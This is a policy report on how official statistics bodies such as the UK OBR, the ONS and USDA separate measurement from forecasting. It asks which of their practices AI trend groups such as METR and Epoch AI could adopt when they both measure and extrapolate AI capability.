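# Separating measurement from forecasting: what AI trend groups can take from official statistics

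## Statistics, forecasts and the groups that publish both about AI

Official statistics are figures that state bodies produce under legal or professional rules on independence, method and release. The best known are gross domestic product (GDP), inflation, unemployment and the census count. Forecasters need these figures to make forecasts and later to test them. Someone who both makes a forecast and compiles the figure used to test it has a reason to skew that figure, and may do so without noticing.

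In AI, the same organization often publishes both measurements and forecasts. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Both also fit trends to their own numbers, and other people use those trends to argue about what AI will be able to do and when. In this report, an AI trend group is an organization that publishes measurements of AI progress and also extrapolates or forecasts it. No statistics act covers such groups. It helps to learn statisticians' vocabulary before asking which of their rules these groups could adopt, because statisticians distinguish several things that most discussions of AI progress conflate.

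### Seven terms and one quarter of GDP

Take GDP growth in the second quarter of some year, April to June. The numbers here are invented.

| When | Figure for the quarter | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.3% | Projection: growth if the average of the past five years continues |
| March | 0.4% | Forecast, which allows for a tax cut due in April |
| Early July | 0.2% | Nowcast from business surveys and card spending |
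| Mid-August | 0.1% | Statistic: the first official estimate, and so the first outturn |
| End of September | 0.3% | Revision, after more firms have sent in their returns |
| A year later | 0.5% | Revision, after a change of method |

A statistic, in the narrow sense used here, is a figure compiled from observations of what has already happened. A nowcast estimates the present or the very recent past before most of those observations arrive. A projection is what a quantity would be if stated assumptions or a past trend held. A forecast is a judgement of what the quantity will be, so other people can score the forecaster against the outcome. They cannot score a projection in the same way, because even if the trend breaks, the projection was still a correct account of what would have followed had it held. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the UK's public finances,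 distinguishes between the two. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* calls the near-term figures that it compares with each month's data a forecast and the 50-year figures projections.

The outturn is the measured value against which people compare an earlier forecast. It usually changes after it is first published. The Cabinet Office's *Statement on Revision Policy* (2019) gives the usual reasons for a revision: fuller information replaces an initial estimate, or methods improve. Each published version of the series is called a vintage. The August vintage above contains 0.1% for the quarter, and the following year's vintage contains 0.5%. The March forecast was 0.3 points too high against the August vintage and 0.1 points too low against the later one. Whoever decides on revisions, or on which vintage counts, therefore affects the forecaster's score.

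The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Forecasts and projections* defines a projection as extending historic data without considering planned policy changes, and a forecast as taking those changes into account. That distinction works for school places and tax receipts. For AI capabilities, where policy is one influence among many, it seems more useful to distinguish the two by whether anyone has committed to a value. The regulator's warnings also apply unchanged to AI. It objects to claims such as "debt has fallen" when the fall is only forecast, and it wants charts to show where the observed data stop.

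In practice, statistics and forecasts overlap. Early GDP estimates appear before all the returns are in, so the compilers have to fill gaps. The archive of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, holds a report on the subject, *Forecasting in the National Accounts at the Office for National Statistics* (2003). Forecasters also use the statistical office's projections. The OBR bases its economic forecast partly on the office's population projections, as the Institute for Government explains.

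### The institutions

A national statistical office, such as the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), is the body whose main job is official statistics. Its share of a country's official statistics ranges from nearly all to less than 40%, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems*. Ministries and agencies supply the rest.

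A central bank's data division typically compiles monetary and financial statistics or the balance of payments, while the same bank also forecasts the economy and sets interest rates. The UN Statistics Division says the data division should be professionally independent of the bank's top management, and it advises against making the bank responsible for the national accounts, the system used to calculate GDP.

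An independent fiscal institution, or fiscal watchdog, forecasts or assesses government finances independently of ministers. The OBR has done this in the UK since 2010. It must by law assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and does so in documents such as the *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). ONS publishes most of the outturns, the actual figures against which the forecasts are checked.

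An AI trend group usually has no separate statistics office, like the ONS, to measure the outcomes it forecasts. The group itself designs the measure, collects the data, publishes the results and extrapolates the trend.

### How the time horizon and the capabilities index work

The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model has a given chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides updated figures. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.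 It then connects each model to tools, tries out the set-up on a small development set of tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in a larger test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

That leaves, for each model, a scatter of successes and failures against task length. METR fits a logistic curve to it, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) sets the curve out in symbols, which in slightly simpler notation are

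$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is how steeply $p$ falls as $t$ grows, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance, the expression inside $\sigma$ must equal $\log 4$, so the 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$ and about a tenth when $\beta = 0.6$.

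GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

A straight line fits fairly well when the horizons of successive frontier models are plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. If the line rises by $b$ doublings a month, the doubling time is $1/b$ months. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. They then extended the line to forecast that, if their results generalize to real software work, within five years AI systems will be able to automate many tasks that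 take a person a month. They estimated that the models of the time had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take some six and a half doublings, or a little under four years at seven months each.

So one abstract contains a measurement (110 minutes), a fitted trend (seven months) and a projection (month-long tasks within five years). Readers can easily mistake the projection for a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's line to tasks as long as a working year, calls its dates an extrapolation. It also shows how many choices go into fitting a trend. One of its fits starts in 2019 and another in 2023, and both leave out models with horizons above 16 hours, beyond which METR calls measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

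A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and any one benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models score almost nothing on it and strong ones almost full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI. The method relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, chosen to best reproduce all the known scores together. In the theory's standard form, the expected score is $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, where $\alpha$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them.

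Such a scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) records that Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale covers so many tests, its points don't directly measure what a model can do. The procedure also estimates everything jointly, so a new benchmark can change an old model's score. The ECI therefore has vintages, as GDP does. *Frontier Lag* used a copy of Epoch's data frozen in April 2026, as a careful economist would do with GDP data.

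### Four failures that separation might prevent

The phrase "conflict of interest" is too broad to design rules with. It covers at least four different problems, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

An owner or funder can put pressure on the organization that does the measuring. A minister might ask the statistical office to delay a bad GDP figure until after an election. An AI trend group would more likely face pressure from a developer that pays for an evaluation or grants access to an unreleased model, and indicates that an unflattering result would end the arrangement. METR tests nonpublic models, so it does depend on developers for access, but that isn't evidence that they have put pressure on it.

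A group that both measures and forecasts AI progress can favour a method that fits its forecast, even without acting in bad faith. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. On their estimate, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a group has publicly predicted steady doubling and then sees growth falter, it can choose between two respectable methods, and one may suit its forecast better. Nguyen and Fithian offer no evidence that METR has ever chosen a method on such grounds.

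In-house forecasters can see data before it is published. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation, and the gap before publication can be much longer. In the meantime, a colleague who knows the result could adjust a public forecast and appear to have predicted it. Forecasters sometimes get early access to official statistics too, but that access can be disclosed. For example, the Office for National Statistics announced that the National Statistician had granted exceptional early access to population projections due out on 28 January 2025, for use in preparing that March's fiscal forecast and February's Monetary Policy Report.

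Finally, a forecaster can resolve its own questions, which means deciding how they came out by a stated rule and source. Suppose METR staff predict that some model will reach a 30-hour horizon by December. METR chooses which models to test and tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. If METR leaves the strongest model untested, the prediction fails. If METR tests it, someone there must still decide whether a reading above the 16-hour limit counts. The OBR does not have this problem when it forecasts GDP, because it does not compile the GDP figures.

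### What the founding norms require

The main codes of official statistics were written chiefly out of concern about governments. The UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics are the international standard. In its guidance on applying them, the UN Statistics Division says professional independence should be written into the statistical law, where a government cannot easily curtail it. It also says a statistical department within a ministry must be free of conflicts arising from the ministry's other work, such as decisions about individual businesses, and should not look like part of the ministry's policy-making branch.

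The list of incompatible activities does not include forecasting. Statistical producers may do a limited amount of experimental or scenario-based work so long as it does not pass as official statistics. A footnote adds the condition that the statisticians should be responsible for concepts, methods and data quality, and should leave assumptions about policy to people outside the statistical system. An AI trend group following this rule would publish the fitted line, and somebody else would take responsibility for the assumption that it continues. This is a strict inference from a rule about state bodies, but it divides the work more clearly than "measure or forecast, never both".

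The European Statistics Code of Practice, which applies to the EU's statistical office and its national counterparts, has the same focus. A staff paper in the UK Statistics Authority's *Committee for Official Statistics Minutes* (November 2012) lists eleven recommendations from the board that monitors the code, including full respect for professional independence, adequate resources, and transparent rules for appointing and dismissing heads of statistics offices. None of the eleven concerns forecasting. The paper also reports that the European Court of Auditors found the Commission and member states had only partly implemented the code, with too little verification or enforcement, which weakens the case for using it as a model.

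In Britain, the eighth annual report of National Statistics described the move to make ONS independent of ministers as particularly important. The current rules, in the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (edition 3.0), are a little broader. They tell producers not to withhold or misrepresent figures "due to political or commercial influence", and the inclusion of commercial influence matters a good deal for AI. The code's ten standards require impartial professional judgement on methods and restrict who sees figures before release, but they do not bar a producer from forecasting.

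The UK Government Statistical Service's *Labelling official statistics* (2019) says that official statistics can come from modelled outputs, which "might include nowcasts, projections or forecasts". The law must cover the producer, and the figures must be public. The department's chief statistician then weighs such things as method, quality and the analysts' freedom from political and commercial pressure. For a forecast, quality includes giving its past performance where appropriate.

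This weakens the simple claim that official statistics keeps measurement and forecasting apart. The claim is false as a principle but roughly half right about practice, because most official forecasts do not carry the official statistics label. The Office for Statistics Regulation confirms this, and the Government Statistical Service accepts that producers may judge projections and forecasts unsuitable for it, usually because of quality or transparency. The Treasury goes further in the UK government's *Spring Statement 2025 data sources* (2025), which describes forecasts as "outside the domain of official statistics". That is hard to reconcile with the labelling guidance.

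The inconsistency is old. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Monitoring Review 9/12* examined whether official projections and forecasts were treated consistently. The UK Statistics Authority's *Committee for Official Statistics Minutes* (2012) record a September discussion of an early draft. Broadly, projections were clearly official statistics and forecasts were not, with a grey area between them. Some outputs in the draft already carried official labels. Members noted that Treasury and OBR forecasts contained judgements about the future effects of government policy.

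National Statistics, the top grade of official statistics, can include projections. HM Revenue & Customs publishes projections of income tax, although it also collects the tax and so has an obvious interest in the subject. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Income Tax Projections* (2012) assessed these projections, and a letter filed under the UK Statistics Authority's *Income Tax Projections* confirmed them as National Statistics.

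The Scottish Fiscal Commission, Scotland's fiscal watchdog, does not want official status, because it would have to seek that status from the government whose finances it forecasts. Instead, according to the Government Statistical Service, it applies the Code voluntarily wherever it can and publishes a statement explaining how. The UK Statistics Authority now encourages any producer of data or analysis outside official statistics to do the same, under a scheme that its regulatory arm runs. It says the Code's principles can apply in charities, universities and companies, among other settings. An AI trend group could start by applying the Code voluntarily, without giving up its forecasts.

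## How the UK's fiscal watchdog forecasts figures that another body measures

Parliament created the OBR in response to concern in 2010 that ministers controlled the official forecasts. The aim was not to separate forecasting from measurement, as the ONS already compiled the figures for GDP and government borrowing.

### Taking the forecast away from the Chancellor

The Industry Act 1975 required the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, to publish two economic forecasts a year. Its forecasters also advised the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, who could change their figures before publication. Peter Sedgwick, who headed the team from 1986 to 1990, gives examples in *Why restricting the role of forecasters is a bad idea*, an article for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking. In the late 1970s, Chancellor Denis Healey adjusted the forecasts in ways that Sedgwick thinks avoided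 bad news about growth and inflation. For 1980, ministers overruled a very pessimistic Treasury view and forecast that GDP would fall by 2.5%. The ONS now puts the fall at 2.1%, so the ministers' forecast was closer than their officials' view.

A politician who overrides a forecaster may therefore be right, but outsiders can't tell whether he had a better argument or just a stronger reason to want a different number.

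Under the fiscal code that preceded the OBR, the National Audit Office, which audits government departments, checked the key assumptions behind the Treasury's forecasts, while the Chancellor remained responsible for the judgements. The explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011) record that an interim OBR under Sir Alan Budd started work on 17 May 2010, in time for the new government's first Budget. The Act then established the office in law. A three-person Budget Responsibility Committee leads it, and the Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint the members.

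The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR "complete discretion" in examining the sustainability of the public finances, and requires it to be objective, transparent and impartial. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and can require officials to explain that information. The Treasury may issue guidance on matters such as timing, but not on forecasting methods. But the OBR must take the government's policies as they are and may not consider what alternatives would do.

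Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the government uses the OBR's forecasts as the official ones for the Budget. It may disagree with them, but must then explain why to Parliament. The Chancellor chooses when to commission a forecast, except under the "fiscal lock", a later addition to the Act. If the government announces measures costing or saving at least 1% of GDP in any year without an OBR forecast, the OBR must report on them without waiting for a commission, unless the measures are a temporary response to an emergency.

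### One forecast round

The Budget of 28 October 2026 shows how the process works. The dates come from the foreword to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). "Pre-measures" means excluding the effects of new tax or spending decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Announcement of the Budget date | Chancellor |
| August to 8 September | Pre-measures forecast of the economy | OBR |
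| 8 September | Final pre-measures forecasts of individual taxes and spending | Departments |
| 18 September | Final pre-measures forecast of the public finances | OBR |
| 25 September | First package of Budget policies | Treasury |
| 2 October | Quick estimate of the package's effects | OBR |
| 9 October | Last policies that could change the economic forecast | Treasury |
| 16 to 22 October | Final forecasts | OBR |
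| 28 October | Budget speech, then publication | Chancellor, then OBR |

The OBR begins with the economy, because tax receipts depend on it. It forecasts wages, profits, prices and unemployment, and some things that most economic forecasters ignore. For example, it needs the number of property sales to forecast the tax on them, as the Institute for Government points out. It sends these figures to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, and to other departments. Staff there run the figures through their own models and send back a forecast for each tax or type of spending. The OBR combines these to forecast borrowing and debt. Since taxes and spending also affect the economy, the OBR and the departments then repeat the process.

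Committee members question the departments' officials in "forecast challenge meetings", as the OBR's *Memorandum of understanding* calls them. Each department supplies a note explaining what has changed since the previous round. The officials advise, but the committee decides how to interpret the latest outturns and which assumptions and models to use.

The OBR includes outturns, or measured figures, in its forecast up to a cut-off date. The September forecast was consistent with the ONS's public finance figures of 21 August. It also included the ONS's estimates of revisions that were not due for publication until 22 September, four days after the OBR sent the forecast to the Chancellor. The OBR disclosed that it had received this information before the public.

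The OBR usually sends the Chancellor a first forecast round about six weeks before the Budget, followed by up to two more. Except in exceptional circumstances, it should deliver the final pre-measures forecast no more than 21 working days before the fiscal event, meaning the Budget or a similar statement. After that it normally takes in no more outturn data. This gives the Chancellor a fixed starting point for choosing policies and deciding by how much to meet the government's fiscal targets, but the forecast becomes out of date as new data come in.

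The gap has grown over time. The OBR's *Review of the Autumn 2021 Budget Spending Review forecast timetable process* gives 14 working days as normal at the time and 24 for that Budget. In 2026 it was 28, counting from 18 September. The OBR acknowledges that, at the Treasury's request, it closed the economic forecast earlier than the memorandum allows, and says it agreed partly to get more time to scrutinize policies. That forecast used market prices from the ten working days to 19 August, and oil and gas futures had risen further by the time the OBR finished its report. The fiscal forecast used later interest rates, so its Bank of England rate was on average a quarter of a percentage point higher than in the economic forecast it was built on. The OBR judged the resulting discrepancies immaterial.

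Meanwhile, the OBR checks the government's costings, which estimate what each new policy will raise or cost. The responsible department writes each estimate, and the OBR questions it until it can certify the figure as "reasonable and central" or the two sides accept that they disagree. In October 2026 the Treasury changed the details of one policy after the deadline. The OBR did not object to the method, but it withheld certification and used the government's figure for the time being.

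### What the OBR does not control

The OBR's judgement is fairly well protected from the government. A Chancellor who dislikes the forecast can change policy or dispute the forecast in public, but has no power to change the number. The OBR also can't improve its record by revising GDP, which the ONS measures. When the OBR evaluated its forecasts in June 2026, it took the outturns from named ONS releases with fixed dates, so readers can check which version of the data it used.

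Measurement and forecasting are much less separate within the government departments that the OBR relies on. The Treasury supplies the outturns for all public spending and runs the cross-government database that holds them. HMRC and DWP forecast the taxes and benefits they administer, monitor the results, and analyse their own errors for the OBR. The OBR can't rebuild their forecasts from the original data because it isn't allowed to see their confidential records of taxpayers and claimants. The OBR and the Treasury also maintain and develop the economic model jointly, according to the OBR's *Working with government*. HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers how they govern it.

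The OBR's independence is narrower than people sometimes assume. It makes the final decisions on its forecasts, but relies on data, models and expertise from organizations with an interest in the results. This arrangement works only as well as the OBR can spot bad assumptions in those organizations' models. Its right to demand explanations helps, but is no substitute for being able to redo the calculations itself.

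### When the ONS changed what counted as borrowing

The separation of forecaster and measurer was tested in 2018 over UK student loans. Suppose the government lends students £10,000 and expects to get £6,000 back. The old treatment counted the whole £10,000 as a loan, which left the deficit unchanged because the government had swapped cash for an asset. Interest then counted as income as it built up, even though many graduates would never pay it. The loss appeared only when the loans went unpaid, often decades later. The new treatment counts £4,000 as spending in the year of the loan and the other £6,000 as lending.

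The ONS had once defended the old treatment. Wonkhe, a higher education policy site, quotes an earlier reply in which the ONS was "firmly of the view" that student loans closely matched the definition of a loan. The OBR had publicly argued the opposite. According to its *Accounting treatment and policy developments affecting student loans*, the OBR discussed the misleading interest income in its 2017 report on fiscal risks and published a working paper in July 2018 on the "fiscal illusions" the accounting created. Two parliamentary committees also called for a change.

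That October, in a box on its *Accounting for student loans*, the OBR compared how different treatments affected the deficit. Andrew McGettigan, a specialist on university finance, reported the results in *October 2018 Budget OBR continues its accounting commentary* (McGettigan, 2018). The existing treatment made the deficit look £12.3 billion smaller in 2018-19 and £14.4 billion smaller in 2020-21 than the "hybrid" treatment the OBR had said it preferred. He also pointed out the absurdity that lending nothing to students would have made the deficit look worse over the forecast period, although the government loses money on the loans.

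The government had promised to keep the deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, below 2% of GDP in 2020-21. In October 2018, the forecast met this target with £15.4 billion to spare, a margin known as headroom. On 17 December, the ONS announced in *New treatment of student loans in the public sector finances* (2018) that it would split each loan into spending and lending. The Resolution Foundation used the OBR's estimates to calculate, in *The ONS could be about to take away the Chancellor's Brexit deal*, that the change could cut the headroom to about £1 billion. No tax, loan or graduate's repayment had changed. David Bailey, who ran the ONS's public sector division, wrote in *Accounting for student loans* (Bailey, 2018) that this was "solely a statistical accounting change", while recognizing that the government's borrowing targets used ONS statistics.

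In March 2019 the OBR kept its central forecast on the old basis instead of adopting its preferred method, saying it still lacked "sufficient clarity" about the details (McGettigan, *An OBR update on student loan accounting changes*, 2019). It published an estimate of the change alongside the forecast. The change could add about £12 billion, or 0.5% of GDP, to the 2020-21 deficit, according to the OBR's *Overview of the March 2019 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2019). That would have used up almost half of the headroom, which had grown to £26.6 billion by then (OBR, *March 2019 Economic and fiscal outlook executive summary*, 2019).

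The ONS adopted the new treatment in autumn 2019, and the OBR republished its forecast on the new basis in December. The effect on borrowing in 2018-19 was £12.4 billion, against an earlier estimate of £10.5 billion, according to City AM's *OBR: Accounting changes push up UK borrowing by £20bn a year*. The OBR had meant to publish before that month's general election. It has discretion over the contents of its forecasts, but it cancelled the release on the advice of the UK's most senior civil servant.

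This is the best evidence in the UK case for separating the two jobs. The OBR was probably right about the accounting, and it strongly influenced the debate. Yet it had to persuade another organization in public, and it couldn't choose when the definition changed. Restating the forecast also mattered, because anyone comparing a 2018 forecast with a 2019 outturn would otherwise have found an error of about £12 billion that had nothing to do with the OBR's view of the economy.

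### Too close to the Treasury, or too powerful

Critics who think the OBR is too close to the Treasury can point to the shared model, the borrowed staff time and the negotiated timetables. Emails released by the OBR show that the two organizations exchanged a paper in May 2021 on redesigning the forecast process. Its overriding aim was to make forecasts more useful and influential for policy decisions without damaging their credibility. The OBR also published its main March 2026 forecast report on the Treasury's website, as it announced in *March 2026 forecast publication and financial market assumptions* (2026).

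The OBR replies that it can't forecast tax revenue without the people who understand the tax system, and that openness is the safeguard. In October 2026 the committee stated that nobody in government had pressed it to change its conclusions, and it published a log of its contacts with ministers, their offices and special advisers. That statement proves little, since people who had given in to pressure might sign it too. The log is better evidence because others can check it, but it doesn't cover the dozens of meetings with ordinary officials, where most of the detailed work happens.

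The events of autumn 2025 showed another weakness. A government that sees a forecast early can give its own account of it while the forecaster has to keep quiet. On 4 November the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, hinted heavily at a tax rise that would break a manifesto promise, and on 13 November she decided against it. Government sources told the *Financial Times* that better OBR forecasts had made this possible. But the OBR had delivered its final pre-measures forecast on 31 October, before the hint, and could not say so publicly at the time, as the University of Strathclyde pointed out. It later published details of its pre-measures rounds in a letter, which it had never done before. Westminster Brief's *OBR: Resignation of Chair* records a critic of the Chancellor telling the Commons that OBR board members had explained this by their concern about partial leaks. Responding to press speculation,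 a minister said that Reeves had known about the letter and been content for the OBR to publish it. In 2026 the Treasury asked to see only one pre-measures round, which at least reduces the number of unpublished forecasts in circulation.

Other critics complain that the OBR has too much power. In the February 2026 parliamentary debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), an opposition speaker quoted the Institute for Fiscal Studies as saying that governments keep as little headroom as possible and fine-tune policy to the OBR's central estimate. The institute proposed fiscal "traffic lights" instead.

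The OBR's figures support the complaint about false precision. By the end of its October 2026 forecast, receipts and spending each exceed £1.5 trillion, and borrowing is the difference between them. An error of 1% in either would be about £15 billion, which is the entire headroom the OBR forecast for 2029-30. But the government, not the OBR, set a pass-or-fail target and left itself so little room. Sedgwick makes much the same argument, and says that publishing fewer forecasts would only make investors suspect that the government was hiding bad news.

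The government considered cutting the OBR to one main forecast a year, but kept two and reduced the number of formal assessments against the government's fiscal targets to one. It cited advice from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). That is compatible with Sedgwick's statement that the IMF regards two official forecasts a year as best practice. The law took longer to change than the policy. In January 2026 the chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to Reeves (*Changes to OBR legislation*, 2026) that the Act still required two assessments and the OBR had made only one that financial year. HM Treasury answered that a clause in that year's finance bill would deal with this, and the OBR has since confirmed the change.

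In March 2026 Reeves presented the new forecast without any new tax or spending decisions that day. ICAEW's *Chancellor holds the line in first ever ‘non-fiscal’ fiscal event* (2026), from an accountants' professional body, called this a first. The reform has not stopped people calculating the headroom, because the target and the forecast are both public. In October Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) compared the new figure with £23.6 billion in March.

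The OBR had no permanent chair during these changes. Richard Hughes resigned on 1 December 2025, after outsiders obtained the November forecast early, and the two remaining committee members led the office jointly. The Treasury opened its search for a successor in February (Markson, 2026, *HMT launches search for next OBR chair*). Reeves chose Jonathan Haskel, an economist who had served on the board of the UK Statistics Authority until 2022 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor Announces Jonathan Haskel as Preferred Chair*). The Treasury Committee published *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) in July, and Haskel signed the October forecast. The rules on judgement remained in place during the vacancy, but the Treasury, whose plans the OBR assesses, ran the search for its next chair.

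### What an AI group would have to give up

Nobody designed these rules for AI, so applying them to METR or Epoch AI is an inference. The largest sacrifice for either group would be giving up measurement or forecasting. METR could keep forecasting time horizons only if another organization chose the tasks and models, ran the tests and decided what to do with readings above 16 hours. If it kept measuring instead, which it is unusually good at, it would have to leave the forecasts to others. Epoch AI would face the same choice with the ECI.

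A group that kept the forecasts would also lose control of how the measure was defined. It could argue for a better measure, as the OBR did over student loans, but it would have to accept the measuring body's decision and restate its forecasts when the measure changed. It would need to state which data it had used and its cutoff date, and accept that its forecasts would look out of date if a new model came out the following week, which could happen often in AI.

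An AI forecasting group could still work with interested parties. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, just as HMRC knows things about taxes, and a forecaster could use their data so long as it made the final judgements itself and published a record of its contacts. But developers can refuse to answer an AI group's questions, whereas the OBR has a legal right to information. The OBR could also rely on the ONS for measurement from the start. An AI group that gave up measurement would first have to find someone to take it over and someone to pay for it.

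## Offices that both measure and forecast

The OBR forecasts GDP and the ONS measures it, but many public bodies forecast figures that they also compile. These bodies have more in common with an AI trend group than the OBR does. Some put the two jobs in separate units with restricted access, and others give both to the same department.

### Crop estimates and the crop outlook

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has gone furthest in separating measurement from forecasting inside one organization. Its National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) surveys farmers and fields to estimate how much of each crop the country is growing. The World Agricultural Outlook Board issues a monthly forecast of supply, use and prices. According to USDA's *FAQs and Resources*, nine committees prepare the forecast, one for each commodity. An analyst from the Outlook Board chairs each committee, and the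 members come from four agencies covering farm programmes, markets, foreign trade and economic research. NASS supplies production figures but isn't one of the four agencies.

Each committee fills in a balance sheet:

$$\text{ending stocks} = \text{opening stocks} + \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{domestic use} - \text{exports}$$

The committee enters NASS's estimate of the US harvest as production and debates alternative assessments until it reaches a consensus. Ending stocks are a small difference between large numbers, so a small percentage error in one of those numbers can cause a much larger one in stocks. Suppose farmers harvest 16 billion bushels of corn and the committee expects 2 billion to be left at the end of the year. Overestimating the harvest by 1% then adds 160 million bushels, or 8%, to the stocks. The error also affects the price forecast, which depends on the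 ratio of stocks to use.

USDA has more control over its own track record when it forecasts foreign crops. Its final figure often follows the foreign government's official data, but only if those data fall within the range USDA thought likely. This rule lets a forecaster reject a measurement that would prove it wrong, though USDA may have good reasons to distrust some governments' harvest figures.

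NASS also does both. It forecasts the harvest during the growing season and afterwards estimates what farmers produced. Its predecessor, the Bureau of Statistics, started forecasting harvests in 1911. Until then, its monthly reports gave the condition of each crop as a percentage, and readers had to work out the expected harvest themselves. Nat Murray, a senior statistician at the bureau, thought one official figure would be less confusing than many private ones. The secretary of agriculture, James Wilson, called cotton "dynamite" and told Murray to try forecasting grain first.

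The statisticians first calculated what past crops would have yielded at 100% condition. If wheat in Kansas was at 80% in July and went on to yield 28 bushels an acre, then wheat at 100% would have yielded 28 ÷ 0.8 = 35 bushels. They averaged this "par" yield over several years, adjusted it for any trend, and multiplied it by the current year's condition. They objected to calling the result a "forecast". Joseph Becker, their chief statistician, explained in 1926 that it showed what the crop would yield if average conditions followed, which this report calls a projection. Most readers took it for a forecast and blamed the statisticians when it was wrong. NASS now calls its in-season figures forecasts.

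### The cotton leak of 1905

USDA's security rules date from a scandal described in *Safeguarding America's Agricultural Statistics*, which Allen (2007) wrote for NASS. Three officials of the Bureau of Statistics used to settle the figures shortly before publication and could then leave the building. One of them, Edwin Holmes, would meet the New York cotton trader Louis Van Riper and tell him the number. The bureau's chief, John Hyde, heard rumours and didn't believe them, but to demonstrate the system's integrity he ordered the three men to stay in the work area until the figures were released.

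Holmes then signalled with a window blind. He and Van Riper guessed the national figure in advance. Holmes raised the blind halfway if the real figure was close to their guess, and set it at another height if it was not. On 2 June 1905, after Holmes had signalled, someone else who had worked on the report asked for a second look, and the officials changed the figure. Van Riper had already traded on the old one. He sent a telegram complaining of a "fraudulent" report, and revealed in his explanation that he had known the number beforehand.

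In a letter to Theodore Roosevelt, James Wilson (1905) called Holmes a "scoundrel". But there was no law against insider trading, so prosecutors took several years to secure a $5,000 fine. Holmes had a financial stake in the estimate, and he may have helped set it as well as leaking it. Allen reports some evidence that he had pushed for a smaller cut in cotton acreage than the 11.4% that the bureau published.

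Willet Hays, an assistant secretary whom Wilson put in temporary charge, replaced the fixed trio with a pool of eight people, four from Washington and four agents from the states, and chose four of them to make the judgement for each major report. Field agents' recommendations arrived in sealed envelopes and stayed in a box with two locks until the doors were locked. Clerks tabulated each source separately, and nobody compared the sources until then, so nobody outside the room could know the national figure. By 1907 board members also reviewed the evidence individually before comparing their recommendations, which made it harder for one person to steer the others.

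In 1909 Congress made it a crime to disclose crop figures early or knowingly issue false ones. It also required the secretary of agriculture to approve each monthly crop report before publication, which could have given a politician control of the figures.

### How lock-up works now

NASS still prepares its most sensitive reports under lock-up, which means anyone who enters the work area must stay until the report is released. NASS's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures* describes the steps. Field offices send encrypted estimates to headquarters, which keeps them encrypted until the area is secure. An officer guards the only entrance, the window shades are sealed, and staff switch off all telephone and internet connections. Staff also leave their phones outside, and security monitors for wireless signals.

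The Outlook Board's analysts work in the same closed area as NASS staff. NASS finishes its crop estimates first and gives them to the analysts, who complete the outlook before both reports appear at noon. The forecasters see the new measurement before the public does, but can't trade on it or talk about it. Journalists used to get the reports about 90 minutes early under embargo, but USDA (2018) announced an end to that access.

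The secretary enters the area just before release, signs the crop report and then receives a briefing on it. NASS says the briefing never changes the report. The Agricultural Statistics Board, whose members are all career civil servants, gives final approval to the numbers. NASS's *Security Pledge* states that the reports don't require departmental approval, which seems to conflict with the wording of the 1909 law. In practice the secretary's signature seems to be a formality, but making that explicit in the law would be safer.

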